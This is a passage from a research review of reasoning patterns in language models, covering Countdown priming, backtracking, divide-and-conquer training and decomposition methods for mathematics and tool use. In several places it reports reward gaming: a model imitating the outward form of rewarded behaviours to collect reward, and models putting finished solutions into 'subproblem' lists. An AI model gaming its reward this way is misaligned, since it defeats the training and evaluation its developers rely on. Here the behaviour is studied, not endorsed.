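Trying several patterns may have helped this model, but selecting the best one made it slightly worse. Selection improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 0.8 points. However, nine scores printed for partial versions of that model are identical to nine listed elsewhere for the fully trained model under fixed instructions, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

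The trained models also changed their patterns very little. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model's use of exploration rose from 10.0% to 12.5%, while its accuracy rose from 33.3% to 40.0%. Most of that gain came from better reasoning within the same pattern, unless many problems switched patterns in both directions.

The CoT Encyclopedia experiment has a different bias, because the models received instructions only on questions they had first got wrong. Across the five benchmarks, they corrected 10.1% to 46.7% of these failures on a second try without instructions, and 17.5% to 68.5% with instructions chosen for each question. The 72.7% baseline on GPQA appears to include the second tries without instructions, so the 8.3-point gain does not come only from trying again.

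But if the model retries only the questions it got wrong, the test misses any right answers that the instruction would have made wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and an instruction would fix 12 of its wrong answers and ruin 12 of its right ones. The model's score would still be 60 if it retried every question, but this test would give it 72. Instructions that only made the answers more variable could therefore look helpful.

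LOT and InjectRBP both learned which patterns to favour from the benchmarks on which they were tested. Chen and colleagues took their odds ratios from GPQA answers and measured the gain on GPQA. Wu, Yu and colleagues describe no separate questions for learning the patterns, and they chose how much credit early moves receive for a right answer by comparing GPQA scores. For Qwen3-14B, the chosen value gave a gain of 2.9 points, but the average gain across all four values was 1.4, and one value did slightly worse than the baseline. InjectRBP stores only about two hundred probabilities, which can't hold the answers to a benchmark, so the resulting bias is probably small, but most of the gains are small too.

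### The best pattern depends on the task and the model

No single reasoning pattern is the most accurate on every task in these experiments. The most direct comparison comes from Wang and colleagues' results for two models before GPSO training. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and instruction | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B, none | 53.3 | 33.3 | 92.1 | 40.5 |
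| Solve directly | 41.7 | 27.5 | 90.1 | 39.3 |
| Reflect and verify | 47.5 | 30.8 | 92.2 | 41.3 |
| Explore several solutions | 55.0 | 34.2 | 91.7 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, none | 48.3 | 33.3 | 93.2 | 47.6 |
| Solve directly | 43.3 | 26.7 | 88.1 | 44.8 |
| Reflect and verify | 50.0 | 33.3 | 92.6 | 47.6 |
| Explore several solutions | 48.3 | 36.7 | 90.3 | 47.5 |

Exploring did best on AIME 2025 for both models, but on MATH-500 it did worse than no instruction. Reflecting raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 and lowered the smaller model's. The gains over no instruction are small. Each AIME score comes from 120 attempts, so the largest gain in the table, 3.4 points, is four more right answers. Asking for a direct solution, without self-reflection, had the only consistent effect, lowering accuracy in all eight comparisons.

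Wu, Yu and colleagues tested whether patterns transfer by taking Qwen3-8B's sequences of moves from one benchmark and making the model follow them on another. On AIME 2025, where the model scored 58.7% unaided, sequences from other mathematics problems raised accuracy to 63.3%. Sequences from science questions and programming tasks lowered it to 57.8% and 56.7%, respectively. This suggests that patterns suit particular subjects, but on the MATH benchmark the programming sequences did almost as well as those from AIME, scoring 93.2% compared with 93.4%.

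The closest evidence for a generally best pattern comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues, who found that broad, top-down and immediate reasoning correlated with correct answers on all three of their problem-solving benchmarks. But the best pattern varied by question, and on GPQA, instructions chosen for each question reached 81.0% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for the patterns that were best overall.

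The closest comparison for decomposition itself is *ThinkPatterns-21k* (2025), a training set that pairs each of 21,000 questions with five kinds of reasoning: an unstructured monologue, decomposition, self-questioning, self-debate and self-criticism. According to the summary in *DialogueReason* (2025), the monologue worked well in general, especially for larger models, while structured patterns mainly helped smaller models and could hold larger ones back. The summary gives no separate result for decomposition.

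The guidance prompts that Li, Kargupta and colleagues tested had the opposite effect, helping the strongest models and hurting the weakest. This may be because a small model can learn a pattern from thousands of examples but still fail to follow a long prompt that describes one.

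## Training on the number game Countdown with and without chosen behaviours

Models often don't use the reasoning pattern a prompt requests. Training a model on example traces is a stronger way to change what it writes. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) used such training to investigate why two models of similar size improved by very different amounts after the same reinforcement learning.

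The test was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. For the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, the paper gives the solution (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The sum 25 + 3 + 4 also makes 32, but it leaves out the 30, and some versions of the game require the player to use every number.

The two models were Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with about three billion parameters. Half the puzzles had three numbers and half had four. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the right format earned a bonus of 0.1. Both models began with low scores. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

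### Four behaviours in a Countdown trace

Gandhi and colleagues suspected that the models already reasoned differently before training. They looked for four behaviours, which were verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. Subgoal setting, the closest of the four to decomposition, is breaking the problem into smaller steps. Backward chaining is working back from the target to what would produce it.

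This short trace, composed for illustration, contains all four.

| Text of the trace | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| The target is 32, and 32 ÷ 4 = 8. | Backward chaining |
| So first I need to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. | Subgoal setting |
| 30 − 25 − 3 = 2, which is not 8. | Verification |
| Subtracting the 3 doesn't work. Go back to 30 − 25 = 5 and add it instead. | Backtracking |
| 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32. | No label |

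The last line solves the subproblem and combines the result with the 4, but none of the four labels covers those steps. Subgoal setting covers only the split. It also overlaps with backward chaining, since working back from 32 produced the subgoal of 8. Other researchers still use the labels. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, for example, includes a prompt that asks a language model to count verification, backtracking and subgoal setting.

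Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to count how often each behaviour appeared. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama-3.2-3B and even Llama-3.1-70B, a model more than 20 times as large. Qwen's verification and backtracking increased as its accuracy rose, while Llama-3.2-3B showed little of either.

Late in training, Qwen no longer wrote remarks such as "which is too high" and tried one calculation after another until it reached the target. It must still have been comparing each result with the target, or it would not have stopped there. A count of explicit checks would leave out these comparisons.

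### Giving Llama the behaviours first

The two models differ in many ways, so comparing them was not enough to show that the behaviours mattered. Gandhi and colleagues therefore varied the behaviours themselves. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to 1,200 Countdown puzzles in five styles: backtracking alone, backtracking with each of the other three behaviours in turn, and all four together. They told it not to use any behaviour outside the chosen style. They then trained the models briefly on 1,000 solutions in one style, which they call priming, and ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

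Priming with backtracking greatly increased what both models gained from reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded the original Qwen.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether longer responses helped just by giving the model more tokens in which to compute. They primed Llama with empty reasoning, and separately with placeholder text as long as the all-behaviours traces. In both cases Llama scored only about 30% to 35%, much the same as without priming, so extra length alone doesn't explain the gain. Empty reasoning even harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviours it had started with.

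Another version of the training set contained only traces in which Claude showed all four behaviours but got the answer wrong. Llama learned just as well from these as from the set with correct solutions, which is good evidence that the priming did not work by teaching Llama the answers. But a wrong answer in Countdown only means the final expression misses the target or breaks a rule. The trace may still contain correct arithmetic and sensible checks, so the result doesn't show that the quality of the reasoning is irrelevant.

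Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) later found, in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, that traces with wrong answers could also be useful for priming. But when they shuffled their best traces so that each was attached to a different problem, reinforcement learning afterwards achieved almost nothing, even though the traces still contained backtracking in the right format. A trace with a wrong answer can apparently still be useful, as long as it is about the problem it is attached to.

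Claude's traces were all about Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general material. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to sort documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, by whether they showed the behaviours. The same model rewrote each document as a question, a line of thought and an answer. This produced two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the behaviours and one with few of them. After further training on the rich set, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning, but it improved little after training on the other set.

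In addition to the filtering, the rewriting model was explicitly told to include the behaviours in the rich set but was given no such instruction for the other set. Some of the behaviours may therefore have come from that model instead of the web pages.

### Subgoal setting declined during training

Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with all four behaviours, then trained it on Countdown with reinforcement learning. The training increased backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining, the two behaviours that explicitly decompose a problem.

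Subgoal setting and backward chaining did persist through training when the priming data paired either one with backtracking alone. Perhaps they were useful when the model didn't have verification as a better option. But their persistence is weak evidence that they helped, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever appears in successful attempts, including habits that didn't contribute to the success.

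All five styles included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether subgoal setting would have been enough by itself, or whether it added anything beyond backtracking.

### Why trying and checking suits this game

Countdown puzzles are small. Two numbers a and b can give six results: a + b, a × b, a − b, b − a, a ÷ b and b ÷ a. With four numbers, the player chooses among six pairs, then three, then one, so the number of possible routes is:

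(6 × 6) × (3 × 6) × (1 × 6) = 3,888

Three numbers can be combined in only 108 ways. Many of these give the same result or are obviously hopeless, and checking one takes a single comparison with the target. Gandhi and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens per response, enough for about 50 attempts at 20 tokens each.

A good subgoal would shorten the search. Once a model has the subgoal of making 8 from 25, 30 and 3, only 108 routes remain, but finding that subgoal is difficult. If the 4 is used last, reaching 32 requires making 28, 36, −28, 8, 128 or 1/8 from the other three numbers, depending on the final operation, and only 8 is possible. Any of the four numbers could come last, which gives 24 subgoals with 108 routes each, or 2,592 in all. A plain search from the starting numbers has the same number of routes to solutions that use one starting number last. Splitting therefore saves work only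 if the model can identify promising subgoals, for example by using the fact that 4 divides 32.

The usual way of generating puzzles may make that skill less useful. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, point out that standard generators keep only puzzles with targets from 1 to 99. Addition and subtraction give a result in that range about half the time, but multiplication and division only about 5% of the time. Most puzzles therefore rely on addition and subtraction, and looking for factors of the target seldom helps. Gandhi and colleagues followed two of the works Park and colleagues cite for this approach, so their puzzles probably had the same bias.

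Park and colleagues generated a more even mix of puzzles and studied the structure of the solutions instead of the wording of the traces. In one puzzle from *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), the target is 16 and the numbers are 96, 11, 78 and 22. One solution is (96 − 78) − (22 ÷ 11), which combines two separately calculated results, 18 and 2, whether or not the model mentions a subgoal. A fall in labelled subgoal setting therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model decomposes problems less, although it could also find such a solution by trial and error.

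After reinforcement learning, the models handled these balanced solutions best. The figures below show how often answers of each shape were correct on four-number puzzles whose final operation is division, averaged over the patterns with that shape.

| Shape of the solution | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers ÷ two numbers | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Three numbers ÷ one number | 77% | 77% | 83% |
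| One number ÷ three numbers | 61% | 76% | 80% |

The hardest shape includes expressions such as A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), where the model must write the first number and the division sign before the complicated part. Park and colleagues call this the "lookahead bottleneck". It is a plausible reason for a model to prefer trying calculations in order, although the gap between the last two shapes nearly disappears in the 3-billion-parameter model.

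### The right amount of backtracking varies

Cai and colleagues tested backtracking more precisely, on Countdown puzzles with four to six numbers. A program searched for solutions and wrote priming traces with a set number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last good step. The table shows accuracy after reinforcement learning.

| Wrong turns per trace | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3.5-2B |
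|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9% | 38.6% | 37.6% | 35.2% |
| 1 | 69.7% | 59.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% |
| 2 | 60.8% | 57.7% | 48.2% | 32.1% |
| 3 | 32.4% | 31.4% | 44.4% | 29.3% |

Training on traces with one wrong turn and a recovery gave the highest accuracy for all four models, including Qwen3.5-2B, released in 2026. This supports Gandhi and colleagues' main result, since traces that went straight to the solution were much less useful. But for three of the four models, traces with three wrong turns gave lower accuracy than traces with none.

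The best number of wrong turns was different for other puzzles. On ARC-1D, where the task is to infer a rule that changes a row of cells, all three models that Cai and colleagues tested did best with no wrong turns, at 90% to 94%. On Sudoku, the two Qwen models did best with five and Llama with ten. When models were trained on Sudoku by reinforcement learning without priming, the reward stayed at 0.1, the amount a model earns for correct formatting.

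Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking, but their Sudoku results are too erratic to show a smooth relationship. Qwen2.5-3B scored 14.4% with no wrong turns, 0% with one, 28.9% with five and 0% with ten, which suggests that training sometimes collapsed.

### More planning in mathematics

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse of the Countdown pattern in mathematics and science. They examined the correct responses a model gave after reinforcement learning to problems it had failed before. For Qwen2.5-7B, these included 87 problems from Minerva-Math and 37 from GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4o labelled six behaviours in the responses. Subgoal setting and summarising progress appeared most often, while verification, backtracking, backward chaining and anticipating errors were much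 less common.

Zhang and colleagues counted behaviours only in correct responses, so these frequencies can't show that any behaviour helped, although the paper calls them each behaviour's "contribution" to success. The counts do show that a model can learn to solve new problems with little visible backtracking.

Another of their experiments suggests why backtracking may be less productive in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B still failed about 29% of its training questions in all four attempts. When the researchers told it only that its answers were wrong, it corrected at least one answer on 7% of these questions, compared with 55% when it received step-by-step critiques from GPT-4o. Some of that gain may come from critiques that revealed the correct method, but giving the model the correct answer alone helped no more than telling it that its answer was wrong. In Countdown,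 by contrast, a model can check whether it has reached the target, and another attempt takes little work.

In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 15-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and function calls. They then had GPT-5.4 divide the model's AIME 2025 traces into steps and label each one.

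| Share of steps | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 5.3% | 8.1% |
| Backtracking | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| Subgoal setting | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Backward chaining | About 0% | 1.0% |
| Unproductive steps, such as repetition | 21.4% | 14.2% |

Accuracy rose from 73.3% to 78.3%. Here subgoal setting grew alongside verification and backtracking. Decomposition may still be important even at 1.4% of steps, because a single split can organise dozens of later steps. Pardinas and colleagues make no causal claim. Their reward also penalised very long responses, which could itself have changed the mix of steps.

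### Learning from training and answering correctly

The priming experiments support the claim that a model's starting behaviours affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning. Training can only reward what a model sometimes does, so a model that never backtracks has no successful backtracking to reinforce. Llama still improved to about 30% while showing few of these behaviours, so Gandhi and colleagues' claim that they are necessary is too strong even for Countdown.

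This finding is separate from the claim that verifying, backtracking or setting subgoals makes a particular answer more likely to be right, though readers often draw that conclusion. Every trace in the wrong-answers set contained these behaviours but reached a wrong answer.

Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, repeated the experiment on questions that a model answers by searching the web. Their four behaviours, which did not include decomposition, were checking information across sources, judging the reliability of sources, adapting the search, and recovering from errors. They primed Qwen3-1.7B with traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash and measured its average score on three benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning.

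| Priming traces | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| Chosen at random | 12.5 | 18.4 |
| Right answers | 12.6 | 20.0 |
| All four behaviours | 11.8 | 22.3 |
| All four behaviours, right answers | 11.3 | 23.6 |
| All four behaviours, wrong answers | 9.3 | 23.5 |

Before reinforcement learning, the models primed for the behaviours did slightly worse than those primed with random traces or right answers. They did better only afterwards, as expected if the behaviours mainly help a model learn. Whether the priming traces ended in right or wrong answers made almost no difference, as in Countdown.

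The behaviours don't account for the whole gain, because random traces from the stronger model produced 4.5 of the 8.4 points. Traces with all four behaviours also averaged 6.8 search steps, compared with 3.9 for traces chosen for right answers, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to search for longer.

Jin and colleagues also tried rewarding the behaviours directly, by adding 0.1 to the reward for each one that appeared in a trace. The model then checked information across sources in 67.3% of traces, compared with 25.2% under ordinary reinforcement learning. But it scored only 7.8 on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, compared with 16.3 under ordinary training. The paper's main results give a lower score for ordinary training, 11.7, but this is still higher than 7.8. Jin and colleagues think the model learned to imitate the outward form of the behaviours to collect the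 reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning had the opposite effect, reducing error recovery from 39.7% of traces to 11.2%, yet the model's GAIA score rose. This fits the finding by Feng and colleagues that traces with more review are usually less accurate.

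## Training models to divide a problem and combine the answers

In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to split competition mathematics problems into parts, solve the parts and then answer the original problem. They compared it with the same model trained to reason in the ordinary way. None of the Countdown experiments trained a model to carry out this whole sequence. The comparison tests decompose-and-combine more directly than any of the prompting or priming experiments.

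Liang and colleagues first gave divide-and-conquer prompts to existing models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 families. Most of the models did worse than with ordinary reasoning, as GPT-4o had with step-wise best-of-N. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the models' training, in which they learn to solve a problem in one continuous trace and get little practice at dividing it. If that is the reason, practice should remove the disadvantage.

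### One model, two prompts

The same model divides the problem and solves it. It first receives a division prompt, with instructions to list subproblems that would lead to a solution, but not to solve the problem. It then receives a solving prompt containing the original problem and the list, with instructions to work through the subproblems in order before giving a final answer.

Each training problem goes through four steps:

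1. The model writes four separate lists of subproblems.
2. It writes eight solutions for each list, or 32 in all.
3. A program compares each final answer with the known answer.
4. The program scores the lists and the solutions for reinforcement learning.

A solution earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The rule for a list is more complicated:

- 0 if it has fewer than three subproblems, or if the program cannot read them
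- 0 if none of its eight solutions is right, but another list led to a right one
- 1 otherwise

Suppose the four lists lead to 0, 1, 5 and 8 right solutions. Their scores are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so a list that led to one right solution scores the same as a list that led to eight. If every list leads to a right solution, or none does, all the readable lists of three or more score 1. Under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used, the model learns nothing about how to divide a problem when all its lists for that problem score the same.

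Luck also affects scores on hard problems. If every solution had a 10% chance of being right regardless of the subproblems, about 40% of the subproblem lists would still score 0.

### Why the lists need a minimum length

Without the minimum, the model stopped proposing useful subproblems as training went on and just solved the original problem. This is probably because both rewards depend on the final answer, so neither directly rewards a good split. Both models were more accurate at first when they did not divide the problem, so listing useless subproblems did not lower their reward.

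Requiring a minimum length stops the model from dropping the list of subproblems, but it doesn't make the subproblems useful. Liang and colleagues first tried scoring each list by the share of its solutions that were correct, and the model began solving problems instead of dividing them. In one example, the task was to add 53.463 and 12.9873 and round to the nearest thousandth. The first "subproblem" contained the sum, 66.4503, the second contained the rounded answer, 66.450, and three more repeated the rounded answer.

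Almost nothing in a solving prompt helps more than a finished solution, so that reward gave the model an incentive to include one. The final rule requires only one correct solution in eight, which weakens the incentive.

### Accuracy before and after training

The tests were AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 (another contest for strong high-school students) and a harder set called Beyond-AIME. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and Pass@32 is the chance that at least one of 32 is. The figures are percentages, averaged over the four tests.

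| Model and stage | Ordinary, Pass@1 | Dividing, Pass@1 | Ordinary, Pass@32 | Dividing, Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 5.6 | 0.4 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 8.2 | 10.4 | 27.0 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 42.7 | 40.2 | 72.1 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 37.5 | 46.1 | 69.0 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, longer setting | 49.9 | 51.3 | 76.9 | 81.6 |

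Dividing problems did worse than ordinary reasoning before training and better afterwards, for both models and on both measures. Training evidently removes the disadvantage, but the size of the resulting advantage is less certain.

The headline gain of 8.6 points, from 37.5 to 46.1, is measured against Qwen3-4B after ordinary training, which had lowered its score from 42.7. That 5.2-point drop accounts for more than half of the gain. Compared with the untrained model's ordinary reasoning, the gain is 3.4 points.

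Liang and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that Qwen3-4B's earlier training had already brought ordinary reasoning close to its limit. But ordinary reasoning rose to 49.9% in the longer setting, where they trained the model on only the 3,700 hardest problems and allowed 16,384 tokens per solution in training instead of 8,192. This counts against their interpretation, although a larger token allowance in the test may explain part of the rise.

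The shorter limit may have caused the drop. A solution that reaches the token limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, so training rewards short solutions even on problems that need long ones. In the longer setting, the model trained to divide problems wrote shorter solutions and hit the limit less often. If it did so in the main experiment too, some of the 8.6 points came from finishing within the limit.

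The longer setting is the fairer comparison because both methods had 32 attempts per training problem. The Pass@1 margin there was 1.4 points, which could be due to chance, since Liang and colleagues give no results from repeated training runs. The Pass@32 margin was 4.7 points, but it came mostly from leads of about three problems on HMMT and two on AIME 2024.

They also taught Qwen3-4B both styles before reinforcement learning, using a much larger Qwen model's solutions to 3,000 problems. After this training, dividing led by 3.0 points on Pass@1 and 1.4 points on Pass@32. After reinforcement learning, its lead shrank to 1.3 points on Pass@1 but grew to 2.4 on Pass@32.

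Dividing a problem therefore seems to help more when the model has many attempts, and another test suggests why. The table shows how often at least one of 1,024 attempts was right, depending on how many different lists of subproblems the model used.

| Use of the 1,024 attempts | AIME 2024 and 2025 | Beyond-AIME | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 92.7% | 83.9% | 75.4% |
| One list, 1,024 solutions | 91.0% | 79.7% | 75.6% |
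| 1,024 lists, one solution each | 93.7% | 84.1% | 82.2% |

With a single list, dividing the problem was no better than ordinary reasoning on HMMT and worse on the other tests. Some mixtures of lists and solutions did better than either extreme, though scores did not rise steadily with the number of lists. Much of the benefit at this scale probably comes from variety, because different lists lead the model to try different approaches. If the benefit came only from working on smaller parts, a single list would have helped too.

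The training carried over to other subjects. After training only on mathematics, the version of Qwen3-4B that divides problems averaged 62.2% on ten tests of general reasoning and programming, compared with 57.1% for the ordinary version. The largest gain was on BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles, where the dividing version scored 27.5% and the ordinary version 13.9%. An answer to BBH counts only if its text exactly matches the expected answer, so formatting may explain some of that gap. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a passage, dividing lowered accuracy by 5.8 points.

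### Right answers that bypass the subproblems

Training improved the dividing model's accuracy but made it less likely to follow its own list of subproblems. Liang and colleagues counted a solution as following the list if it mentioned every subproblem except possibly the last. The share of solutions that did so fell from 72.1% before training to 42.6% after training in the longer setting.

They then trained a version that earned a reward only if it both followed the format and got the answer right. This version worked through its subproblems most consistently, following the format 92.1% of the time, but it was the least accurate of the three. Its Pass@1 score was 45.2%, compared with 51.3% without the format requirement and 49.9% for ordinary reasoning in the longer setting.

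This result doesn't prove that working through the parts is harmful, because the requirement concerns labels, and a model can solve every part without labeling it. Liang and colleagues plausibly attribute the loss to strict formatting. Still, the result makes it hard to credit the 51.3% to the complete decompose-and-combine sequence.

One of their examples shows how little the labels can mean. The problem gives three equations for positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c*:

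5/a = b + c, 10/b = c + a, 13/c = a + b

The task is to write *a* + *b* + *c* as a fraction *m*/*n* in lowest terms and find *m* + *n*. The list has five subproblems: rewrite the equations, simplify them with new variables, solve for those variables, recover *a*, *b* and *c*, and add them.

The model solves the whole problem under the heading for the first subproblem. It finds that ab = 1, bc = 9 and ac = 4, so the numbers are 2/3, 3/2 and 6, their sum is 49/6, and the answer is 55. It then writes that "this seems to directly solve the problem" but goes through the other headings anyway. Under the second, it discusses whether the equations have a geometric meaning. Under the fifth, it gives an argument that the solution is unique, which the problem doesn't ask for. A program that counts headings would find five pieces of sub-reasoning, although the model solved the problem in the first.

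Liang and colleagues chose this example to show that dividing a problem makes reasoning more concise. The solution is shorter than the ordinary one (3,328 tokens versus 5,072), but most of the text after the first heading is padding.

### Unchecked parts and the lemma

The training never checks the answers to subproblems, because the data contain correct answers only for the original problems. Liang and colleagues argue that the final answer is a good enough substitute, and offer a lemma in support. Let sᵢ be 1 if the model solves subproblem i and 0 if it does not, and let C be the same for the original problem. The lemma is:

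Cov(sᵢ, C) ≥ 0

If a model is no more likely to get the final answer wrong when it solves a part correctly, then rewarding correct final answers also tends to reward correct answers to the parts.

The proof assumes that solving the parts is what leads to the final answer, and that solving one more part, with the rest unchanged, never lowers the chance of a correct final answer. A test of decomposition should establish both assumptions. The three-equation example shows that the model can reach the final answer before it gets to most of the parts.

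The lemma also needs a condition that the proof leaves out. Suppose a problem has two parts, and the chance of a right final answer depends on them like this:

| Parts solved | Chance of a right final answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Only the first | 20% |
| Only the second | 90% |
| Both | 100% |

Solving another part always makes a right final answer more likely, as the proof requires. But if the model always solves exactly one part, perhaps because it runs out of tokens for the other, its final answer is right 20% of the time when it solves the first part and 90% of the time when it solves the second. Rewarding right final answers would then reinforce failure on the first part. The lemma holds if the parts succeed or fail independently, or tend to succeed together, but Liang and colleagues do not show that either condition is met.

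*From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) describes a way to reward a model for solving subproblems. A program checks the answer to each subproblem and gives credit only for correct answers that come before the first wrong one. A model that solves the first, second and fourth of four subproblems earns credit for two, so it gains nothing by skipping to a later answer.

### Sub-questions as hints during training

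Another method, A2D, uses decomposition to help a model learn and then removes it. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of one model. They train one copy, the decomposer, to write sub-questions. The decomposer earns a reward if its sub-questions are in the right format and at least one of several attempts to solve the problem using them succeeds.

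The other copy, the reasoner, then trains on mathematics problems. When it does badly on one, it tries again with the decomposer's sub-questions in the prompt. It then learns to write the successful solutions from the question alone, so it needs no sub-questions in the final test.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary GRPO | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.9% | 23.4% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% |
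| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.8% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% | 13.7% | 14.4% |

These are average scores on eight mathematics tests. The gain over ordinary GRPO is 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B and about one point for the others. More than half of the 3.1 points comes from the two AIME exams. On AIME 2025, the model's score rose from 8.3% to 17.1%, or from about 20 correct answers to 41 in 240 attempts.

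The extra attempts A2D gives the model at hard problems don't fully explain its gain. When Chen, Qin and colleagues doubled the attempts per problem in ordinary GRPO from 32 to 64, Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.2%, slightly less than with 32.

Keeping the sub-questions in the prompt throughout training and testing was less successful. On AIME 2024, this version led A2D for the first 100 training steps, then stopped improving and fell behind. Chen, Qin and colleagues think the model came to rely on the sub-questions and explored less. Their result fits that explanation but isn't a separate test of it.

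A2D's sub-questions raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy even before the reasoner was trained. But when Liang and colleagues had the same model divide problems and solve the parts, its accuracy fell from 5.6% to 0.4%. The prompts could explain the difference, because Liang and colleagues required the model to solve every subproblem in order, while A2D offers the sub-questions as tips that the model can ignore. A2D's sub-questions also come from a trained decomposer.

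The sub-questions are also much vaguer than subproblems. The decomposer writes about two per problem, in roughly 50 to 60 tokens total. In one example, a class has 50 students, of whom 28 take part in a mathematics programme, 21 in a science club and 6 in neither, and the model must find how many take part in both. The sub-questions are about how to apply set theory and how to set up equations. Answering them would not give the model partial results to combine into the final answer, 5. Because the sub-questions suggest a method instead, A2D is better evidence that hints help than that decomposing a problem and combining the answers does.

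When the researchers removed the format reward and scored the decomposer by average accuracy, it wrote a full solution to this problem instead of sub-questions, much as the model trained by Liang and colleagues had.

### Dividing requests that need tools

Decomposition may matter more when a model has to act. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *D-CORE*, studied models that use software tools to carry out requests, such as deciding on a refund for a flight. They divided Qwen3-8B's traces into thoughts and labelled each as decomposition, reflection, verification or deduction. In conversations with several turns, the model showed what they call "lazy reasoning", doing little decomposition and a lot of reflection, much of it unproductive.

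In the first of the method's two stages, the model receives a request and a correct sequence of tool calls, and splits the request into subtasks. It then reasons through each subtask. A program joins the pieces into one trace and keeps the trace only if its tool calls match the correct ones. The model trains on 40,000 examples made this way.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on 5,000 examples. After the first stage, the model's attempts at a request are so alike that they often earn the same reward, and GRPO then has nothing to compare. Xu and colleagues fill the gap with a small bonus for each token:

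bonus = min(0.1 × H, 0.5)

H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model is. Models tend to be uncertain at tokens where they reflect, so the bonus restores some of the reflection that the first stage suppressed.

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on multi-turn tasks from BFCLv3, a test of function calling, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

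| Training | BFCLv3, multi-turn | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 29.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning only | 26.8% | 31.5% |
| Decomposed examples only | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| Decomposed examples, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.4% | 45.2% |
| Decomposed examples, then reinforcement learning with the bonus | 63.8% | 47.6% |

These gains are far larger than those in mathematics. As in Countdown, reinforcement learning achieved much more after the model had seen suitable examples. The bonus itself raised the τ-bench score by 2.4 points but lowered the multi-turn score by 3.6.

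Xu and colleagues attribute 6% of multi-turn errors to lazy reasoning, down from 45%. But they identify lazy reasoning by the number of tokens and how often the model reflects, and the first stage directly reduces reflection. This share would therefore probably fall even if the model planned no better.

It is also unclear how much of the accuracy gain comes from decomposition, because the examples taught the model correct tool calls too. When Xu and colleagues left out both the correct calls and the sample splits that guide the model, it still divided 73.8% of requests successfully, but its τ-bench score was 20.3%, below the untrained model's 29.0%. With both included, the score was 37.1%. When a stronger model, Qwen3-Max, supplied the calls in place of the known correct ones, the score was 29.6%.

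Splitting requests therefore helped little or not at all when there were no reliable solutions to guide the split. A better test of decomposition would be to train another model on the same correct tool calls, but with ordinary reasoning around them.

### Parts that the model writes separately

In all these methods, a model can mix the parts together in one trace. *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having a model write the parts of a computer program separately. It trains one copy of the model to plan the program as a set of functions and describe each one. Another copy writes each function from the plan without seeing the code for the others.

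A computer can then combine the parts in many ways. If the model writes k versions of each of n functions, there are kⁿ possible programs. For example, with eight versions of each of six functions, the model writes 48 functions, which can be combined into 8⁶, or 262,144, programs. Running a program takes much less compute than having a model write one, so the computer can test thousands of combinations.

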